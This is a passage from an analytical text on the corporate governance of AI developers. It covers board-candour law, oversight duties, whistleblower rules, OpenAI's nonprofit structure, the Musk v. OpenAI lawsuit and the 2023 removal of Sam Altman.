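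The directors in both cases would almost certainly have wanted to know. *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020) concerned a less obvious omission. John Haley, the chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, negotiated its merger with Willis, an insurance broker, and was to lead the combined company. After he signed the deal, a large Willis shareholder showed him a pay proposal that could have brought him more than $140 million over three years, compared with about $24 million in his last three years at Towers. Towers shareholders disliked the merger terms, so Haley went back to negotiate better ones. According to the complaint, he never told his board about the pay proposal.

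The trial court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the directors already knew Haley would run a larger company and earn more, and that the proposal was not binding. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (opinion on Justia). Shareholders can challenge a board's decision on this ground if a director did not disclose a material personal interest that a reasonable board member would have thought significant. Information is material if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making a careful decision. Haley's directors knew he had a conflict but did not know its size, and the chair of the board's pay committee testified that he would have wanted to know.

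Sherry (2020) reports in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* that one justice dissented, reasoning that the details added nothing material to what the board knew. The majority let the case go ahead without finding that Haley had done wrong. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a chief executive to defend an omission by pointing out that the directors knew the general picture. The law firm Pillsbury advises boards to ask the people involved in a deal about their conflicts instead of waiting for them to speak up.

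Stollmeyer's case went through a full trial. He had almost all his wealth in Mindbody shares and wanted to sell, and his incomplete reports let Vista get ahead of other bidders. In December 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a finding of disloyalty and damages of $1 a share, which left him owing about $48 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vista Wins Novel Appeal Ruling in $2 Billion Mindbody Deal Case*. The court cleared Vista of helping him mislead the shareholders.

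These cases all concern the sale of a company, where a price gives a judge something to measure. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, observes that courts have said much less about what directors must tell one another than about what companies must tell shareholders. Courts have said even less about withheld information that would have led the board to look for a new chief executive, when withholding it did the company no short-term harm. OpenAI's former directors, for example, complained that Sam Altman had not told them in advance about the release of ChatGPT.

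A case closer to that kind occurred at McDonald's in 2019, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee. He denied that there had been others, and the board let him keep his severance. After a tip from an employee the following year, the company found evidence of three more relationships and sued him for deceiving the board. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million. His concealment affected only the terms of his departure, because the directors were already willing to remove him.

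### What a director can demand

A director who suspects an omission has a right to inspect the company's records under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code. *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) concerned the limits of this right. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm was its largest shareholder. The other directors approved a major refinancing that he opposed, and the company withheld documents from him because it said they contained confidential legal advice.

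Laster ordered the company to hand over most of what Kalisman wanted. A board's lawyers advise all of its directors, so the majority cannot use the company's legal privilege against one of them. He recognised three exceptions. The directors may have agreed in advance to limit access. The board may form a committee with the excluded director's knowledge, and the committee may hire its own lawyers. Or a director may have become so clearly an opponent of the company that he could no longer reasonably expect its lawyers to be advising him too.

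If the chief executive is also a director, the other directors cannot get advice on a dismissal from the company's lawyers and keep it from the chief executive unless they have formed a committee that the chief executive knows about or are in open conflict with the chief executive. This makes it legally awkward to plan a dismissal in secret. The exception for open conflict can also work against a dissenting director, who may lose access to the company's legal advice by announcing that the chief executive should go. The director would still have a claim to ordinary records such as accounts and test results.

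Managers cannot claim the company's attorney-client privilege for themselves. In 2020 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that executives at WeWork, the office-rental company, could not withhold the company's legal advice from a committee of its board.

A director's right to inspect records covers only documents, so one director cannot use it to make an engineer answer questions, although a majority of the board can order the engineer to answer. It also would not have exposed Evans, because none of Macmillan's directors would have thought to request a record of his telephone calls.

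### What the board must find out for itself

Delaware law also expects directors to make sure that information reaches them. *Caremark* (1996) arose after a health-care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them reports on whether the company is obeying the law. He also thought a claim for failing to do so was among the hardest to win in corporate law.

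The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), in which a bank had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treats such a failure as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot shield them from liability for it. The shareholders lost because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

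Most claims since then have ended the same way. Nearly every large company has a compliance department and a committee that receives reports, which is usually enough to defeat the claim that directors made no attempt to oversee the company. Plaintiffs must then show that the directors saw warnings and chose to ignore them, so a chief executive who keeps warnings from the board protects the directors as well. Because plaintiffs sue on the company's behalf, they must also persuade a judge that at least half of the current directors could not fairly decide whether to sue.

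Shareholders need internal documents to prove any of this before a trial, and they have a right to request them. Since 2025, however, Delaware has normally limited these requests to formal records, such as minutes and papers the board received. These records don't include emails that an executive kept from the board.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) succeeded because the board's formal records contained almost nothing about food safety. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors and the company's own tests had found problems for years, but management did not report them to the board. The directors had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and the minutes showed no sign that they had. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead because a company that makes only ice cream depends on that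 ice cream being safe. The case settled for $60 million.

In 2021 a similar claim against Boeing's directors survived a motion to dismiss, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on management to decide when to raise the subject. After the first crash, the directors treated it largely as a public-relations problem. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the claim.

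In the McDonald's litigation of 2023, Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must gather information in their own area of responsibility and report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. A head of safety at an AI developer would have the same duty. About five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors. The case against Fairhurst ended too, because those directors had the power to decide whether to pursue him, and the plaintiffs recovered no money.

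An AI developer, like Blue Bell, depends on a few similar products, but the directors' duty of oversight mainly concerns obedience to the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risk. For years most safety testing of AI models was voluntary, so a board that never asked about it could have argued that it had only misjudged a business risk. That argument has been weaker since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

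### Why a strict board may hear less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) argue that independent directors may be worse informed than other directors. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both jobs better with information that only he has. He wants the board's advice but does not want to be overruled. An independent board is more likely to overrule him once it knows the facts, so he has more reason to withhold them. Courts, however, usually assume that independent directors are better judges of a chief executive.

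A simplified version shows the logic. Let A be what the board's advice is worth to the chief executive, and L what he loses if the board overrules him. Let m be the probability that the board will overrule him if it knows the facts, so a strict board has a high m. Let q be the probability that the board learns the facts even if he says nothing.

If he tells the board, he gains A and expects to lose mL. If he stays silent, he expects to lose only qmL. He therefore tells the board when

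A > (1 − q)mL.

Suppose A is 6, L is 20 and q is 0.25. The chief executive will speak only if m is below 0.4. If shareholders gain 10 from good advice and 40 whenever an informed board overrules him, a fairly friendly board with an m of 0.35 is worth 10 + 0.35 × 40 = 24 to them. A strict board with an m of 0.9 hears nothing from him and is worth 0.25 × 0.9 × 40 = 9. In Adams and Ferreira's fuller model, the board also decides how closely to monitor, but they too conclude that shareholders can do better with a board that is not fully independent.

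This is a good argument against judging a board only by how many outsiders it has, but a weaker one for friendly directors, because it takes q as given. If the board had its own sources and q were 0.7, the chief executive would gain so little from silence that he would tell even the strict board. Shareholders would then get 10 + 36 = 46, far more than with the friendly board.

The simplified version also leaves out any punishment for concealment. Suppose the board would dismiss a chief executive it caught hiding something, and he would lose an extra 50 as a result. With q at 0.25, silence carries an expected penalty of 12.5, which is enough to make him open with any board, however strict. If q is only 0.05, the penalty falls to 2.5 and he will again hide things from a strict board. A legal duty of candour works the same way and has little effect on executives who do not expect anyone to find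 out.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tests whether outsiders' access to information matters. Companies choose their own boards, so comparing those that have many outside directors with those that have few is unreliable. The researchers instead used rules from around 2000 that forced some listed American companies to add outsiders. They measured how hard a company was for outsiders to understand by the number of financial analysts following it and the accuracy and consistency of the analysts' forecasts.

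On average, adding outsiders made little difference to performance, which improved at companies that were easy to understand and worsened at those that were hard to understand. The result fits the friendly-board theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that outsiders give poor advice about complicated businesses. Ease of understanding was measured by how well analysts predict profits, which is quite different from how well a director can judge a dangerous capability in an AI model. If anything, such a capability is harder to judge from outside, since analysts do not see the tests.

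### Staff who report to the board

Reports from employees are the most obvious way to raise the chance that a board learns of a problem. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Whether the board finds out can depend on who receives a report first. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, staff could report violations anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. The policy provided for reports about that officer's own conduct to go to directors.

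SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million that train the largest models to have an anonymous reporting channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. At least once a quarter, these developers must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This process therefore entitles the outside directors, but not the chief executive, to see a report that accuses the chief executive of misleading the board.

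The law forbids retaliation against these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar job who can investigate. The statute does not name outside directors among the recipients, so an engineer who writes privately to a director may be less protected than one who uses the company's reporting channel.

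Other whistleblower protections depend on who the employee is and what the report concerns. California also has a general law protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, and requires those companies' audit committees to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. The Act covers Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic, but generally not OpenAI while it remains private. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

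An employee who thinks a legal product is too dangerous to release has much less protection if they cannot point to a broken rule or a specific danger. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers who report substantial dangers to public safety or violations of law.

Reporting channels may bring directors complaints that they cannot assess, and some will come from people with a grudge. Executives who expect every disagreement to reach the board may also write less down, which would leave directors worse informed. A committee with its own technical staff can assess such complaints better than a busy outside director can, and OpenAI has a safety committee that could do this.

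### A safety test reported as complete

Suppose a Delaware public benefit corporation in California develops AI models and has annual revenue of $2 billion. Its board consists of the chief executive and six outside directors. The company's published framework requires twelve safety tests on the final version of a model before release. The staff have run nine on that version, and their results for the other three come from a version two months older. The chief executive shows the board a slide describing the testing as complete, and the directors let the release go ahead on Monday.

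The chief executive might have an honest explanation, perhaps that the model changed so little that the older results still apply. That could be reasonable, but the directors could not have judged it without knowing that the tests were missing. Under the standard in *Haley*, a reasonable director would surely want to know that the company was about to break its own published rule.

Several people could have told the board about the missing tests. The head of testing knows which tests the team ran, and the engineers know which version of the model they used. If an outside laboratory was supposed to run one of the missing tests, it knows that it never received the final model. A director with no knowledge of biology or cybersecurity could find the gap by asking for a table that lists each test, its date and the version tested, and having the head of testing present it without the chief executive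 in the room.

If the board learns the truth on Friday, four of its seven directors can vote to delay the release without going to court. A director who cannot persuade three others can demand the test reports under section 220(d), but a lawsuit to enforce the demand would take weeks.

The legal remedies are less useful after Monday. Under *Macmillan*, a court can cancel a decision that a board made because someone deceived it, and the directors can shut down a service that runs on the company's own computers. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, no court order can recall it.

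The board can also dismiss the chief executive. The contract determines whether the board then owes severance, and it may define misconduct so narrowly that the board would have to prove an intentional lie to avoid paying. An employee's message warning the chief executive about the three missing tests would be strong evidence of such a lie. Without it, the board might prove only carelessness, and the chief executive might leave with the full payment.

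The company could sue for breach of candour or, if the chief executive was careless, for gross negligence. But it can recover only its losses, which may be very small if no accident follows. Stollmeyer owed $48 million because his omissions lowered the price of a company. Outsiders harmed by the model would have no claim under corporate law, though they might be able to sue the company on other grounds.

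If the company repeated the claim to the public, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of the company's annual revenue, and the company would pay it, not the chief executive.

The outside directors would probably escape liability. If they had a safety committee that received regular reports, section 141(e) would protect their reliance on the slide, and shareholders could not show that the directors had ignored a warning they never received. If the minutes showed that the board had not discussed testing in two years, the case would look more like Blue Bell's. The 2% ownership minimum for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty would not apply to such a claim.

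## Nonprofit control and capped profit: boards without owners

In most companies, shareholders who think the directors have failed to control the chief executive can elect new directors. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity, which has no shareholders, and from 2019 to 2025 the charity's board also controlled a business that took money from investors. On paper, OpenAI's chief executive was among the easiest in the industry to dismiss, but the directors who had that power were accountable to almost nobody.

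### Why nonprofits exist

The law professor Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation for why nonprofits exist in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who buys a meal can judge what they got for their money, but someone who gives $100 to feed people in another country cannot see whether the food arrived. An owner who could keep the leftover money would have a reason to send less. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit reduces it because the law forbids the organization to distribute its surplus to the people who control it, though it can still pay salaries.

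The ban reassures donors, but it also means nobody gains personally from making the managers work well. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, so it depends on gifts, loans and its own earnings. In 2017, OpenAI's founders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would cost more to build than donors would give.

Hansmann also divided nonprofits by who elects the board. Members of a social club elect theirs, so they can vote out bad managers. At most museums and hospitals, the directors choose their own successors, and a donor who dislikes how they run the institution can only stop giving. The threat of losing donations is serious for a charity that depends on them and weak for one with other funding. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, made his last payment in September 2020, more than a year after Microsoft agreed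 to invest $1 billion in the company.

### A board that chooses itself

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that Delaware charities commonly make their directors their only members. An outsider therefore cannot buy votes or nominate rival candidates. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the board refused. Delaware courts' tests for poison pills and postponed meetings rarely apply to these boards, because outsiders have no vote for the directors to obstruct.

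The absence of shareholders who elect the board protects a nonprofit's directors better than a classified board would, since even a classified board must eventually stand for election by shareholders. It does not protect executives, because a majority of the directors can dismiss an officer, and investors who disagree cannot elect a friendlier board. Directors who are also the nonprofit's members can normally remove one another, which directors of an ordinary corporation cannot do.

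A chief executive who wins over a charity's self-perpetuating board is hard to remove. Suppose five of nine directors want a new chief executive, but two of them resign before the vote. The chief executive's four supporters now outnumber the other three, so they can fill both empty seats and hold six of the nine. Shareholders of a listed company could vote out the new majority at later annual meetings, but nobody outside the charity's board can.

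### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors supply money and a general partner runs the business. The nonprofit moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the new business, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

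The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner and through it controlled the partnership. The general partner also managed another company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The for-profit business had no board of its own, as Bloomberg Law notes, so the nonprofit's directors were responsible for both the nonprofit and the business.

Tax law gave OpenAI's nonprofit a reason to keep control of its partnership. In a 2003 case about a hospital charity called St. David's, a federal appeals court held that when a charity enters a partnership and retains control, courts presume that the partnership mainly serves the charity's purposes. Aprill and her co-authors think OpenAI designed its structure with such rules in mind. OpenAI's partnership had to put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profit, and its contracts with the nonprofit had to be on arm's-length terms or better.

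OpenAI's 2019 announcement, by co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as those about payouts.

The rules covered only money invested in the partnership. A director whose own company bought from OpenAI, or competed with it, could still count as having no stake. So could a chief executive without shares, despite having an obvious interest in keeping the job. Sam Altman held no shares directly and had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund.

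Investors and employees accepted these priorities in writing. A notice at the top of their documents stated that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the general partner could reinvest all the cash in research. Another warning advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI (quoted in Aprill et al.). Delaware allows partnership agreements to limit the duties that managers owe to investors, so an investor who thought the board had destroyed value by dismissing a good chief executive would have had a weak case.

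### What the cap paid

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and later investors accepted lower caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for up to $20 billion in profits, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion, so its cap fell from 20 times its investment to six.

A witness for OpenAI put the total cap at "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive profits only after the business had paid out that much. Suppose the cap was exactly $250 billion. If the business paid out $100 billion over its lifetime, investors and employees would receive all of it. If it paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would get $50 billion, or 17%. At $1 trillion, it would get $750 billion, or 75%. Since the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit has instead owned a quarter of the business, which pays it more than the capped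 structure would have unless total payouts exceed about $333 billion.

Under the cap, the charity gained financially only from enormous success. A plan certain to pay out $240 billion would have given all of it to investors and employees and nothing to the charity. A gamble with a 10% chance of paying $1 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing would have been worth, on average, $25 billion to investors and employees and $75 billion to the charity. Directors who cared only about the charity's income would have preferred the gamble. The directors' duty was to the mission, but the cap by itself gave them no financial reason to be careful.

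The cap probably did little to restrain investors and employees. In late 2023 the business was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, about a third of the total limit, so they still had plenty to gain from growth. The limit on Microsoft's 2023 investment was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, that limit would have grown from $60 billion to about $179 billion by January 2030, so it would have taken little from an investor willing to wait.

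### Dismissing the chief executive on paper

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman and his ally Brockman. If the other four agreed, they could dismiss Altman as chief executive even at a meeting attended by all six. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Altman could not replace the directors, and unlike Musk at SpaceX, he could not veto his own removal.

The decision also applied to the whole group, because the nonprofit controlled the general partner that managed the business. No second board had to agree. Microsoft, which Aprill and her co-authors describe as owning 49% of the operating company, had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Four directors, most of whom had no financial stake in the business, could remove the head of a company worth more than $80 billion for reasons unrelated to profit.

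Nothing in the governing documents, however, obliged the staff to stay afterwards or kept Microsoft from hiring the person the board had dismissed.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

If the board neglects the mission, the state attorney general is the main person who can act. Delaware's attorney general can sue to protect the nonprofit's assets and to hold its directors to their duties. California's attorney general may have authority over charitable assets located there, but Delaware handles disputes over who sits on the board. Aprill and her co-authors call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits and doubt that state and federal regulators have the budgets to take on a company of this size.

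An attorney general supervises the use of charitable assets but has no vote on the chief executive. To get a court to intervene in a decision to dismiss or keep an executive, the office would have to show that the directors had breached their duties. It has more influence when a charity wants to restructure, because directors who need to know whether the state will sue have a reason to negotiate. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to use that influence against OpenAI's proposed restructuring. Most of its signatories probably had no right to sue.

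The federal tax authority can withdraw a charity's exemption, but it mostly checks that the charity has some valid charitable purpose and cares much less whether this is the purpose its founders wrote down. A charity can report a change of purpose on its annual tax form.

Directors have a limited power to sue one another. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let outvoted trustees challenge the majority, reasoning that others could supplement the attorney general's power. Delaware allows only a charity's members to sue on its behalf. Directors are usually members while they serve, so a director removed by the others may lose the right to sue. Aprill and her co-authors think ousted directors might still find a way to sue.

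Donors can occasionally sue too. One donor funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would move to another medical school if the university did not meet the terms. The university failed to appoint anyone qualified, and in 2005 a California court let the donor sue. Delaware courts generally treat an unconditional gift as the charity's own property, to use for any of its stated purposes, so a donor there has a better chance if the gift came with specific conditions.

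### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He sued in federal court in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, undo the 2025 restructuring, and remove Altman and Brockman (Gold and Delouya 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). If he had won all of this, an outsider with no vote would have removed a chief executive whom the board wanted to keep.

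Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He had to show that he intended to create a trust, that it held property and that it had a charitable purpose. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because she considered it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she agreed that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit company would cause serious and irreparable harm.

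OpenAI then asked her to decide the case without a trial. Its lawyers argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, that Musk had given up any claim by donating through intermediary funds, and that he had named no specific purpose for his gifts. She rejected the motion after a hearing in January 2026, citing *Holt*, the Los Angeles case and a leading legal guide under which donors can sue.

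The evidence was mixed. In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop paying unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". But OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company himself and wanted to control it. Altman also sent Musk the terms of the new partnership in August 2018, before it launched, and Musk did not reply.

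The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks and included hours of testimony about Altman's 2023 dismissal. Musk sought court orders rather than ordinary damages, so the judge had to decide the case and the nine jurors only advised her. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found that he had sued too late. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

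A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year limit, so the jury had to decide whether Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. He said the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the profit caps. Gonzalez Rogers described the deal as keeping a cap but letting it grow. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit partnership of 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

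The time limit for suing is especially hard on donors when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' returns were capped. By the time a donor can show that such protections have failed, the deadline may have passed.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding in court that day and adopted it in a written order on May 20. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* stresses that neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. They also did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust, or whether a judge may remove a charity's executives at a donor's request. Her ruling that Musk could sue as a donor is still useful to other plaintiffs, although a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

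Musk promised to appeal. Because part of the case was still open, including his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal immediately. When Mondaq wrote about the case some time after August 10, he had neither received that judgment nor filed an appeal, and the judge had sent the whole dispute to mediation. Infobae's November report, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), mentions only his promise to appeal. It also says that a Texas trial over his companies' separate competition claims against OpenAI will start on March 15, 2027.

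### The dispute over charity control

Aprill and her co-authors regard OpenAI's structure as carefully built but still dependent on the people who ran it. They think the directors, who believed Altman was obstructing their oversight, were probably doing their duty when they dismissed him. But they also suspect that Altman had gathered so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge. In their view, nobody else is well placed to protect the mission if the board does not.

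Alliance for Justice, an American association of advocacy groups, replies that pairings of charities and companies have worked in education and entertainment and will continue. It thinks OpenAI's board exercised the right kind of control but did not foresee how much power the employees had. European experience supports this more hopeful view. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, point to Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, all governed by foundations with charitable missions. Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen had earlier found that such companies in Denmark did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. OpenAI's charity had no separate company board to supervise. However, none of the four European companies had to raise billions of dollars from outsiders within a few years.

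In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that even inventive structures can contain the profit motive, because a company that needs huge amounts of capital and scarce talent has to satisfy the people who provide them. OpenAI's investors did accept the cap and the warnings, which suggests that the profit motive can be limited by negotiation, but they did so when the company was worth far less. To hold investors to such terms, a board has to be able to do without more of their money.

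A student-written note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), predicts that AI companies' public purposes will give way to profit. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it avoids some public harm and $110 if it doesn't. A bidder who plans to allow the harm offers $105. Each small shareholder gains $5 a share by selling and knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, so even shareholders who dislike the harm will sell.

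Nobody could have bought control of OpenAI, because it was not for sale and the board could refuse any offer. OpenAI's lawyers say the company has not drifted from its mission, because the mission is unchanged and a nonprofit still controls the business. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified at the trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had generated a great deal of value for the charity, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

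Critics answer that a charity's wealth is the wrong measure. Loui and Horwitz, two of Aprill's co-authors, argue in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that a charity may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI faced none. If the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, a large fortune cannot replace the power to delay a product or dismiss a chief executive. The critics have the better argument, because a charity that wanted only money could have sold the business and given the proceeds away.

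Some of the pressure to weaken that power came from inside the company. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was tax risk, since a charity can lose its exemption if it benefits private interests too much. The plan does not show that Altman was trying to protect his job, but it would have taken the business away from the only board that could dismiss him. The nonprofit still had control in November 2023, when its directors voted to remove him.

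## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI announced that the directors of its nonprofit had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Four days later they agreed to reinstate him as chief executive. For more than two years, the main public sources on the dismissal were a short announcement, a summary of a law firm's findings and interviews with people who had taken sides. Most of the participants then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which also made many of their messages public.

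The sworn testimony deserves more weight than the interviews, though every witness had a personal interest in the dispute. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats over the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was chief scientist at the time, has since started another AI company. But he also estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he had a financial reason not to damage its chief executive. Altman was defending his job, because Musk had asked the court to remove him. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

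### A board of six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the remaining directors did not replace them. That left Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, who was the chairman and OpenAI's president, and three independent directors. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. With six directors, four votes made a majority, compared with five on the nine-member board.

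In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until departures left a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he repeated that he had considered it for a year and said he had discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman was safe during that year because enough board members were unlikely to vote against him, not because any rule protected him.

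### Sutskever's memo

Murati put her complaints in writing on September 30, 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list that she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that constant panic and shifting priorities were causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from others.

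In 2023 Sutskever told the independent directors about his own worries, and they asked him for supporting evidence. He testified that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo to the three independent directors in a form that would disappear after they read it. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

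OpenAI's lawyer got Sutskever to concede during the deposition that he had not spoken to most of the people the main memo described. The memo claimed that Altman had lost his previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it with that executive. The memo also suggested several people the directors might interview, but Sutskever knew of no director who had discussed doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

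The directors relied on more than the memo. Toner testified in a recorded deposition that Sutskever's approach was the starting point, but that the ground for dismissal was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In testimony, she also mentioned his "manipulation of board processes" (quoted in Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*).

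### What the directors believe Altman concealed

Altman gave much the same answer under oath to most of the accusations. He testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider. Piedmont Exedra reports that he refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He admitted to telling "the occasional lie", in the words of Daily Journal, though he was talking about his life in general, not the board.

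The best-known accusation concerns the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Daily Journal, Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media, not from management. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) add that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. In Slashdot's extract, she first heard of the release because an employee had asked another director about it, though both accounts may be true. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its success, so its managers may have sincerely thought the launch was too minor to bring to the board. Toner took the silence as a sign that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. That would be a reasonable inference if such silence were habitual, but a single launch is weak evidence for it.

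Toner made the accusation about the OpenAI Startup Fund in a podcast interview in May 2024, not in sworn testimony. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. He had given up control of the fund the month before the interview (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI told reporters that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. At the trial, Altman testified more broadly that he had disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where they mattered.

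A stake barred a director from some votes, so the directors needed to know what each of them owned. Owning a fund on paper without sharing in its profits is different from having a stake, but it was up to the directors to decide whether the fund counted.

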